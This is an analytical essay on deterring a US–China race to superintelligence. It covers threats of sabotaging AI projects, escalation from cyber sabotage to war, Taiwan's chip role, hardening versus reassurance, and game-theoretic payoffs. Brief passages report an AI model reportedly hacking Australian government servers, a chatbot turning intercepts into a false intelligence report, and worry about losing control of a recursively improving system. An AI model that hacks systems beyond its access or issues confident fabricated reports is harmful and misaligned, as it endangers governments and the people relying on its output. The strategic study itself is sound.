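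Abecassis notes that governments often dislike risk, so a government might stop racing, even if racing had the better average outcome, because it feared losing a huge investment or starting a war. But Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then block the attack. The threat of sabotage therefore gives states a reason to move quickly and secretly.

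### Vague red lines

Abecassis argues that a red line works only if a state cannot reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, and if rivals can monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Hendrycks and his co-authors give the example of an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research.

A laboratory could get most of the benefit of a recursion without crossing that line. If people still do a twentieth of the research at their usual speed and AI does the rest almost instantly, research goes twenty times as fast as before, or somewhat less if chips run short. The laboratory could still honestly deny that its research was fully autonomous. Abecassis and others call this salami slicing, because the state takes what it wants in steps too small to justify a response.

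Governments that draw the line further back face a different problem, because training a model to program well also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the developer intends that. Developers can't predict exactly how capable a new model will be, and they can often improve it a good deal after its main training. Barnett and Scher add that rivals might get no early warning if a small amount of extra training were enough to make an existing model dangerous.

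The proposed remedy is transparency, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a state without good information could miss a rival's decisive advance or sabotage harmless work.

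Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. Laws also restrain people with imprecise words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to be useful, but they think governments could begin with a rough line and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, an early, mild attack would show that a rival had gone too far. Delaney makes a similar point about NATO. Its members have never said exactly when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

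These examples show that a state can leave its response uncertain, but they involve acts that everyone notices, such as a power grid failing or a jet crossing a border. With AI, the act is uncertain too. A government that doesn't know whether its rival has started a recursion can't use mild attacks to show what it won't tolerate, because the rival may not know what it is supposed to stop doing. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply works only if inspections or very good spying make it fairly clear what the rival is doing.

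Abecassis prefers earlier lines that outsiders can see, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja don't rule out earlier lines. Such limits would solve much of the monitoring problem, but states would have to give up a lot of useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

### Whether rivals would act

Even with a clear line, a government might do nothing when a rival crosses it. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. To attack, a government would have to be highly confident that the model would soon let its rival dominate it, and it might lack that confidence, especially if its own AI was only slightly behind. It might also fear escalation more than domination. If the rival thought the government's warnings were a bluff, they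 would not deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies and military hackers prepare for such attacks anyway, and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. Some support for this comes from Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026), which mentions that China's state security minister recently wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. As for the outrage, Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once officials understand the danger, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

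This reply is convincing about preparation but not about the decision to attack. American planners studied attacks on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes in some detail, but two presidents decided against them. The minister's warning was about infrastructure, which is a much smaller worry than losing the nuclear deterrent. Norms can take decades to change, while on most forecasts a recursion would leave a rival months or a few years. Delaney's 60% for Chinese action seems a little high for peacetime, given that it requires a six-month delay and not just an attempt.

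Doubts about whether a state could carry out the sabotage also weaken the threat. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a state needs to hit only the project that threatens it, which may depend on a handful of sites. This is a fair answer while training is concentrated, but it gets weaker as developers spread their computing over more sites.

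### Whether the threat is legitimate

Rehman and his co-authors also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the criticism confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and a rival that threatens its project is trying to preserve a balance of power.

If a government were about to gain unlimited power over everyone else, most people would probably accept sabotage to stop it. But both sides would claim to be defending themselves, and an American company trying to build a better AI scientist may not intend to dominate China. International law also offers little support for sabotage. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many governments would include an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is neither. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in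 1981, the Security Council condemned the strike unanimously, with American support.

Coercion also has a practical drawback. A president who slowed American AI because China threatened to sabotage it would look weak, and Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to call this giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests the government could say it was slowing down over its own safety concerns. Khrushchev could withdraw from Cuba partly because he could point to an American promise not to invade, so a threat probably works better if it comes with an excuse for complying. Hendrycks and Khoja's moral argument, even if it is right, doesn't give a president such an excuse.

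### Whether mutual restraint could last

Some critics go further and argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning that whatever the two sides choose, at least one could do better by changing its choice. They reason that superintelligence might bring almost unlimited wealth and power, so even a slim chance of winning makes racing the best choice. This follows if the prize is infinite, because any chance of winning it then has infinite expected value. But the same reasoning would justify spending a country's entire income on AI, which no government does.

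Restraint can be stable when the prize is finite. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100, a racing cost of 5 and other losses of 50, neither side gains by racing as long as each puts its own chance of success below 55%. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

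Restraint may not be the only stable outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each country 3 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They would give the lone racer 4 if AGI were sure to be decisive. With these payoffs, a country that is certain its rival will hold back gains nothing by racing, but one with any doubt should race, because if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

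If the threat of sabotage takes a point from a lone racer, then a country whose rival holds back gets 3 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If the rival is racing, racing is still better, assuming that the 1 point already allows for sabotage by both sides. So the threat could help two cautious countries stay cautious, but it might not end a race that had already begun.

A state also has less reason to stop if its rival might sabotage it anyway. Suppose an attack would cause 30 in other losses, and the chance of an attack is 90% if the state races and 40% if it doesn't. Racing then raises the chance of an attack by only 50 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 15. With the cost of 5 and the prize of 100 as before, racing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%. If stopping made the state completely safe, the threshold would be 32%.

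To deter a state, a threat has to come with a believable promise not to attack if the state complies. Covert sabotage makes that promise hard to believe, because a state that could damage a rival's AI without getting caught would be tempted to do it for ordinary commercial or military advantage. Secrecy lets MAIM work without attribution, but it also makes restraint harder to reward.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't address this directly. They argue more generally that critics ask too much of MAIM when they judge it by the theory of nuclear deterrence, since nuclear deterrence has worked even though reality often strained its assumptions. They also see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would give states a reason to accept inspections and, later, enforceable agreements. This is the most plausible route to stability, because inspectors could show each side that the other was holding back. Delaney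 agrees that a lasting regime depends on verification, since without it each side would feel pressure to break out first. But both governments would first have to get through an early period with threats of sabotage and no inspections.

### The proposal in 2026

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not appear to have revised MAIM in 2026. Mazarr's February essay mentions only the September 2025 reply as a later addition. Most of the new proposals come from critics, and they reverse one of MAIM's main recommendations. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure and to promise not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry. Under MAIM, greater resilience would weaken everyone's threats of sabotage and might look like preparation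 for a bid for dominance.

Mazarr expects a gradual approach. If superintelligence arrives through many small steps, and in some fields years before others, no single moment will offer anyone complete dominance, so there will be no "grab" for a rival to sabotage. He allows that leaders who expected a sudden shift might still be tempted to attack. But he therefore thinks that keeping data centres vulnerable, as recommended, gives up real protection to prevent an event that probably won't happen. That conclusion is less secure if gradual progress ends in a recursion, the case Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind.

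### If hacking stops working

MAIM looks least dangerous while states can disrupt a project without killing anyone, for example by hacking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this may not last, because developers of valuable AI will take security more seriously, governments will help them, and large numbers of AI systems could find and fix software flaws. Better surveillance could also make it harder for insiders to tamper with a project. If both kinds of sabotage became impractical, a state could enforce its threats only with missiles.

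Repeated use might also reduce the number of workable sabotage methods, which Barnett and Scher suggest could eventually fall to zero. AI will help attackers find new weaknesses too, so hacking may remain possible. But even today, hacking is an uncertain tool for sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that few cyberattacks have had very large effects, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces.

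Better algorithms and chips would also let developers do more with smaller data centres, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI development for a while but not to stop it permanently. They still think deterrence deserves study because a delay could give researchers time to make AI safer. They don't claim to know whether deterrence would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

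A slow approach makes this problem worse because defenders have more years to block the quieter kinds of sabotage before the most dangerous AI arrives. A government that had promised to stop a recursion might then be unable to hack into its rival's systems. It would have to let the rival continue or fire missiles at a data centre, possibly without being sure that the recursion was happening there.

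## How sabotage could escalate to war

The Stuxnet worm seriously damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, but neither it nor the cyberattacks that followed led to military strikes or war. Engineers at Natanz didn't know at first why the centrifuges were breaking. A security company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010, and two years later American newspapers reported that the United States and Israel had built it. American officials believed that Iran retaliated with cyberattacks of its own. In August 2012 malicious software wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on the websites of 46 banks and other financial companies.

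The victim of sabotage against an AI project would probably go through similar stages. It has to discover the sabotage, work out who did it and decide how to respond. War becomes much more likely if either government then thinks a larger attack has begun.

### From a failed training run to open conflict

Sabotage won't escalate if the developer blames its own mistakes for the failed training run. But engineers who find one intrusion will search for others, and what they find may look worse than the attacker intended. Hackers who can read a data centre's files can often delete them too, and the victim can't tell which they planned to do. In 2023 Western agencies exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group with lasting access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, which describes a cyber war game, mentions the official assessment that this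 access was preparation for disruption in a crisis. If the same group were found in an AI laboratory's systems, American officials might suspect preparation for war even if China only wanted to slow a training run. An attacker can reduce this risk by making a weapon that harms only its target. Stuxnet spread to computers around the world but did physical damage only where it found the particular equipment used at Natanz.

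Working out who was responsible for sabotage can take months, and early guesses may be wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into unclassified American military networks, and some officials suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who helped them.

AI increases the number of possible suspects behind an act of sabotage. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) says that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked group that had used Anthropic's models to track American warships and research weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, argues that AI could now also cause hostile acts with no political decision behind them. It discusses an OpenAI model that hacked into Australian government servers.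 Australia is an American ally and had little reason to take this for an American attack, but China might have reacted very differently if the servers had been Chinese.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises have simulated a crisis like this, with participants playing the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which the advisers had to recommend a response to a massive cyberattack while the government was struggling to identify the attacker. RAND ran the scenario four times with different people. About a week of game time passed before the advisers met again, but a real president might be under pressure to act sooner. Doubt about who was responsible prevents escalation only if leaders are willing to wait, which is easier if they can ask the suspected government directly.

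A government that is sure who attacked it can still respond quietly. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. Washington knew, but kept the secret because publicity would have brought demands to widen the war. The United States and China could also stay quiet about sabotage of each other's AI. Keeping the secret would be harder, though, because the victim might be a private company with investors to inform and employees who talk to journalists.

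Retaliation in kind could also lead to continuing sabotage by both sides. In the simplest version of Root's model of the race to AGI, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Both economies would grow fastest if both cooperated, but whatever the other does, each country does better by choosing sabotage, so both choose it. When Root adds the possibility of preemptive strikes, the rivalry becomes less stable.

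Leaders might think such an exchange is safe because neither side would risk nuclear war over it. According to what political scientists call the stability-instability paradox, small attacks become less risky if nuclear weapons make a big war unthinkable. *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* recounts that Kenneth Waltz expected nuclear weapons to bring more small wars for this reason. But neither Waltz nor Robert Jervis was confident that governments could control escalation.

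Sabotage is most dangerous when it affects something the victim needs for its defence. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) warned about command and warning systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If a country attacked them to win a conventional battle, its enemy might think a nuclear strike was coming. AI data centres could create a similar problem. The Pentagon wants AI to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, so an attack on a laboratory's computers might also disable tools that American commanders were using. The commanders would then have to judge, with less information than usual, whether the attacker had meant to blind them. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping military work on separate machines and telling rivals so.

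### How often cyberattacks have escalated

Most of the evidence points to restraint. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011, mostly at a low level. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 cyber operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that attacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them.

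None of those 272 operations is known to have started a war. That is still consistent with a risk of up to about 1.1% per operation (at 95% confidence). A high risk per operation is therefore unlikely, but a small one could add up over a long campaign of sabotage.

People also seem to react less strongly to hacking than to bombs. For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the US should respond to various attacks. Support for military retaliation was considerably lower after a cyberattack, even when people thought the damage was comparable. Governments sometimes use hacking to avoid a more violent response. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and the military reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. There are exceptions. In May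 2019, Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

War games have had similar results. Schneider reviewed six annual games held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016. In five of them, the players launched no cyberattacks until conventional fighting had begun. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer later ran a larger experiment with 580 players, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Teams led a nuclear-armed country through a crisis. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system might be vulnerable to hacking, some learned that they could hack their opponent's, some learned both, and some learned neither.

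Players' fears about their own system gave them no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, although vulnerable teams were more inclined to automate nuclear launches or let lower-ranking officers order them. Teams that could hack the other side were more worrying, because confidence in their cyberweapon encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. If real governments behave like this, a leading country that thinks its AI has found a way into a rival's command system may be more dangerous than the frightened rival.

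CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games run as a randomized trial in 2023. The level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. However, the players faced fairly ordinary military AI, not a rival that was about to become unbeatable.

War games are also fairly weak evidence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that most games described as analytic have few runs and too few controls, and that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to assess. The two experiments avoid some of these problems by comparing groups, but no experiment can make players feel that their country might cease to exist.

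### Why restraint may fail when survival is at stake

The attackers mostly expected to get away with the operations in these datasets. Governments that feared a violent response presumably didn't attack, so their cases are missing. The victims could also wait to respond. A bank recovers after its website goes down for a day, and its government can impose sanctions a year later. A country that loses the computers it was relying on to avoid permanent defeat has much less reason to wait.

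Here are some invented chances for a single act of sabotage. Each applies only if the steps above it have happened:

| Step | Ordinary sabotage | Survival seems at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The victim discovers the sabotage | 50% | 50% |
| The victim blames a rival government | 60% | 60% |
| The victim responds with more than hacking | 20% | 50% |
| The response leads to war | 10% | 30% |
| **War after one act of sabotage** | **0.6%** | **4.5%** |
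| **War after ten independent acts** | **6%** | **37%** |

If a third of these wars became nuclear, one act of ordinary sabotage would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. At that level of risk, sabotage was worthwhile in the earlier comparison with bombing if domination was more than a tenth as bad as nuclear war. With the figures in the last column, the added risk is 1.5 points, so sabotage would be worthwhile only if domination were more than three-quarters as bad. A government that judges sabotage by the record of ordinary hacking could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

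Another RAND exercise gives some idea of how beliefs about AI affect the response. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The advisers first learned from American intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

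Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. They also gave more serious thought to options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Following their advice would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes. Those who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

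Predd and colleagues didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who already favoured tough policies may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. The participants were advising an American president, and Chinese officials might have reacted differently. Even so, the pattern fits the theory of preventive war.

Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes take military action when they see themselves falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Their evidence is what they noticed while running the game, so how often players would attack under controlled conditions is unknown. But it does show that some people playing a losing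 government find an attack reasonable.

### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

In September 2026 some news outlets ran headlines saying that AI had already brought the United States and China close to war. The best known was probably Biddle's (2026) *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, which the Intercept published on 28 September. Biddle's article was about an incident that CNN had revealed ten days earlier in Lillis and Cohen (2026). *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, as the CNN article was titled, relied on four unnamed sources.

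According to CNN, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot this spring, during the war with Iran, about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. Schuler notes that this format apparently made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence.

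The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the error and called it off. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying.

Other coverage adds little independent confirmation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) carried a news agency's summary of CNN's story, and the military commands that journalists contacted did not respond. Three Democratic senators asked inspectors general to investigate this reported AI failure and another, a strike in Iran that allegedly relied on outdated map data. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish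 what happened.

If CNN's account is right, this was a failure of a military decision aid. It involved no sabotage, and no AI system acted on its own; people asked the question, planned the boarding and cancelled it. Neither country's AI projects were in dispute. The rivalry over AI may have contributed indirectly. American officials told CNN that they must not fall behind in using AI in case they have to fight China.

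The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one of the unnamed sources and seems exaggerated. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. China is much stronger now, and forcibly boarding a ship near an ongoing war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection. War would still have required several more decisions by both sides. Biddle goes further than the source and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, which would have required many more decisions than war.

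The incident shows how a false alarm about sabotage could spread. An analyst might ask a chatbot whether a failed training run was China's work and get a confident, wrong answer in the format of an official report. Someone could also cause such a mistake on purpose. Rendall and colleagues mention that adversaries can manipulate AI systems, and that third parties could use AI to deceive governments on a large scale. A checking procedure, or perhaps one sceptical official, caught the error about the ship in time. Officials would have less time to check if leaders thought a rival's AI was about to escape their reach.

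### Why Taiwan matters

The United States and China could also go to war over Taiwan, which the Chinese government claims as its territory and which makes most of the world's best AI chips. In a 2021 study, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that the island had 92% of the world's manufacturing capacity for the most advanced logic chips. That share has probably fallen since TSMC began production in Arizona, but American AI still depends heavily on Taiwan.

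A blockade of Taiwan could let China slow American AI without attacking the United States itself. Suppose American developers have 300 units of computing power and add 300 a year, while Chinese developers have 100 and add 100 a year. After two years the United States would have 900 units and China 300, a lead of three to one. If a blockade stopped 90% of new American chips but only 30% of new Chinese ones, because American export controls had already pushed China towards making its own, the United States would instead have 360 units and China 240, a lead of one and a half to one.

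The figures are invented. A blockade would also do China great harm, and the United States might respond by sinking Chinese ships or cutting off the foreign equipment and materials that Chinese chip factories need. China already wants Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, but an expected American lead in superintelligence would give it another reason to act. The chips would also give the United States another reason to defend the island. In Intelligence Rising, disrupting the chip supply tended to slow AI development without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

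As more chip factories open in the United States, a blockade of Taiwan would do less harm to American AI. A Chinese government that saw a blockade as its best means of stopping an American project might want to impose one before it lost its effect. But if Chinese leaders thought Washington would care less about Taiwan once the United States had its own factories, they might wait for a better chance to take the island. A gradual approach to superintelligence gives both incentives time to develop, and it isn't clear which would be stronger.

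A crisis over Taiwan would also make sabotage harder to interpret. In CSIS's game, the Chinese side opened by attacking ports on the American West Coast, disrupting them for roughly three to five days while railways and aviation kept working. Even three days can matter if troops and ammunition have to leave through those ports. If an AI data centre failed in the same week, American officials would probably suspect that both were part of one plan, even if Chinese hackers had broken into the data centre's systems months earlier for a different purpose.

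### Fear for nuclear forces

A war over Taiwan could threaten China's nuclear forces without anyone intending it. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American forces would want to destroy the launchers to protect their ships, and Chinese leaders might not be able to tell this from an attempt to disarm them. They would fear disarmament more if they believed American AI could find every launcher. Fearon doubts that AI could do this, but Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

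The same warning is more likely to signal a real attack during a crisis than on an ordinary day. Suppose that 90% of disarming attacks would begin with a failure in the victim's command network, and that there is a 5% chance of such a failure on a day without an attack. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is perhaps 0.01%, a failure raises it to only about 0.2%, and officials will sensibly treat the failure as a technical fault. If leaders already think there is a 5% chance of an attack that day, the same failure raises it to about 49%.

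They would have little time to find out which it was. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the Pentagon believes China is moving towards a policy of launching its own missiles on warning of an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the risk of miscalculation could be particularly high if leaders also had to cope with huge streams of AI-generated data.

The wargame players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* didn't rush to use nuclear weapons when they learned that their command system might be vulnerable, which suggests that sabotage might not lead to nuclear war. But they faced only the possibility of being hacked, while Chinese leaders in this situation might see their launchers exploding as their command network failed, and believe that the United States had an AI nobody fully understood. Those leaders would be more likely to wait if they were confident that some of their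 submarines and missiles would survive further attacks.

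## Other ways to reduce the incentive to attack

A government that trusts its missiles to survive can wait rather than attack, and other measures might also make it willing to wait. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller describes three strategies for a country that fears an attack on its AI. It can protect its projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rivals so that they see less need to attack.

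A short calculation shows what each strategy changes. Let V be the harm that the attacker hopes to prevent, q the chance that an attack prevents it, and C the cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile if

qV > C.

If V is 60, q is 50% and C is 15, the attacker expects to prevent 30 units of harm at a cost of 15, so it attacks. Protection would stop it by lowering q below 25%, threats by raising C above 30, and reassurance by lowering V below 30. Each measure weakens a different condition for a preventive attack. Protection leaves the attacker without a workable attack, threats make the cost intolerable, and reassurance reduces the loss the attacker expects.

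### Protecting AI projects

Mueller's protective measures include air defences, disguise, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity, some of it perhaps in allied countries. They don't depend on a rival believing a threat or a promise. But the defender must pay for them in advance, and a partial defence may be worth little because the attacker can target whatever is still weak. For example, if missiles can't reach the chips, agents might still bribe or kill the researchers.

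Protection also discourages attacks only if the attacker loses something by failing. Hackers with a 5% chance of success per attempt have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, and they may lose very little each time they fail. So protection probably does more to discourage missile strikes than hacking. Mueller's protective strategy also includes destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, which could start the war that the defender wanted to avoid.

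In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed a mainly protective strategy for the United States called AGI Rideout. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where to "ride out" a first strike is to survive it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. It would not try to slow AI down, but it would put avoiding disaster and keeping future leaders' options open ahead of winning the race.

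Preparing to counter a rival's weapons weakens the belief that AI would be decisive. If American leaders expect to be able to counter whatever Chinese AI produces, they have less reason to attack it.

According to a detailed but anonymous review, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller want a new agency to speed up countermeasures and a national intelligence centre to watch for dangerous uses of AI. The reviewer thinks this contradicts Frelinger and Mueller's doubt that anyone can reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI. This objection seems answerable, because a military has to build and test most weapons before using them, which gives spies more to find than a model on a company's servers does.

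A more serious objection, raised by the reviewer, is that if AI improves itself fast enough, countermeasures may always come too late, and riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. This is most plausible for cyberweapons, which need no factories. Undersea sensors would have to be built, which would give the United States more time to respond.

### Whether hardening prevents attacks or provokes them

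Rideout conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable and see hardening as a likely bid for dominance. Mueller replies, in effect, that most protective measures add little to a country's power to attack. That is true of the measures themselves, but a rival that fears superintelligence worries about what the developer might build under their protection.

Suppose, using the earlier figures, that the rival isn't sure the AI will be decisive. It loses 15 units by attacking today in either case, but the attack prevents an average of 30 units of harm if the AI will be decisive and none if it won't. While the project is vulnerable to attack, the rival does best to wait until it knows more, provided that it would find out in time to attack.

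Now suppose the developer starts moving its chips underground, which will cut the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 20%. After the move, an attack would prevent only 12 units of harm and would no longer be worthwhile. The rival has to attack now or never, and it attacks now if it thinks the AI is more than 50% likely to be decisive:

| Rival's estimate that the AI will be decisive | Chance of attack if the project stays exposed | Chance of attack if hardening has begun |
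|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 100%, at once |
| 80% | 80% | 100%, at once |

The middle column is somewhat unfair to MAIM, because fear of sabotage might keep the developer from building decisive AI. Even so, the example suggests that hardening is safest early in a gradual approach, when few leaders expect AI to be decisive, and most dangerous once leaders come to expect it. There is little sign that Chinese leaders expect American AI to cancel their nuclear deterrent, so the case for hardening looks better now than it may in a few years.

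A hardened project is also harder for outsiders to stop if its owner is losing control of it. Rideout does little to reassure a rival about this, and anyone who thinks loss of control is the main danger has good reason to prefer that projects stay vulnerable. There is less reason to object when a country protects its missiles and submarines, because doing so makes AI less likely to be decisive and does not protect a bid for dominance.

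Mazarr would combine hardening with a promise not to attack China's AI. India and Pakistan made a similar promise about each other's nuclear facilities in 1988 and have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, even in their brief conflict of May 2025, when India struck deep inside Pakistan. But a list of AI sites would show an attacker where to strike, and it would be hard to reconcile with Mazarr's advice to conceal some of them.

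### Threatening punishment

Threats may cost less than protection, because the United States and China already pay for armed forces that could carry them out. Mueller thinks these forces do much to discourage a large attack, since crippling the American AI industry would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties.

Threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's own AI may not be enough to deter an attack. A country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its AI programme to destroy the leader's more valuable one. The leader would then have to threaten something else, such as ports or military bases, and the attacker might doubt that the leader would strike those over a data centre. Mueller mentions that a country could make escalation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians. MAIM's supporters advise the opposite, keeping data centres far from cities.

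Threats are least effective against hidden attacks. If an attacker expects to gain 30 from an attack and lose 40 if punished, the threat deters it only if punishment is more than 75% likely. A victim that identified the culprit half the time could not deter this attack. Mueller thinks attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. He regards better attribution as a clear gain, since it makes threats more believable without making anyone else less safe.

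Punishment also does nothing about what the attacker fears will happen if it holds back. In 1941 Japan's leaders knew that the United States had a far larger economy, but they attacked because they were running out of oil under an American embargo and expected to grow weaker. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly.

### Reassurance and shared benefits

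Reassurance is meant to make that defeat less frightening. Mueller's options include joint work between American and Chinese companies, openness about American plans, and deliberately leaving AI projects vulnerable. He warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments will believe actions over words. Even if the United States stopped racing, Chinese leaders might not conclude that it was harmless.

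He also notes that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. This works for trade, where each side can stop if the other cheats, but works poorly for decisive AI, because the leader would no longer need anything from its rival. Sharing the benefits therefore only partly solves the commitment problem.

How much a promise to share benefits helps depends on how much an attack would destroy. In the earlier example of two equal states, a decisive leader takes everything after the current period, so waiting is worth 0.5 to its rival. Suppose the leader promises the rival half of all later benefits, which would be worth 4.5 today. If the rival believes the leader will keep its word with probability r, waiting is worth 0.5 + 4.5r. An attack that would destroy half of the benefits is worth 2.5, so the promise prevents it if r is above 44%. An attack that would destroy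 only a tenth is worth 4.5, so r must be above 89%. A promise that the rival only half believes could therefore prevent a very destructive war, but probably not sabotage, which would destroy much less.

The promise would be easier to believe if the leader couldn't break it alone. Mueller suggests that even an international project without China might reassure Beijing, if America's partners seemed likely to restrain Washington. The partners would need real control over the chips or the model to do this, and an American government that expected decisive AI would be reluctant to give them that control.

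### Agreeing not to build superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman want to prevent the shift in power through an agreement not to build superintelligence. They argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should prefer this, because a race could provoke a war or end in losing control of a system stronger than any army. They add that winning the race could destroy democracy at home, since the few people in charge of such a system would be more powerful than everyone who was supposed to restrain them.

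They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a country should hold back if p is above about 11%. This is why they think inspections needn't be perfect.

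The result depends heavily on the 2. Let W be the value of racing alone. A country should then hold back if

p > 1/(11 − W).

If W is 9, p has to be above 50%, and if W is 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in effect choose a high W, because they would rank racing alone as the best outcome if AGI were sure to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they count war, loss of control and the end of democracy as losses for the winner. A president who expected to control the system might not see the end of democracy as a loss.

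Inspections can help even when W is high, as long as they catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose W is 15, and a country that is caught cheating ends up in an ordinary race worth 1. If d is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth d + 15(1 − d), which is less than 10 when d is above 36%. But if the breakout time is only a few weeks, inspectors may catch the cheating too late.

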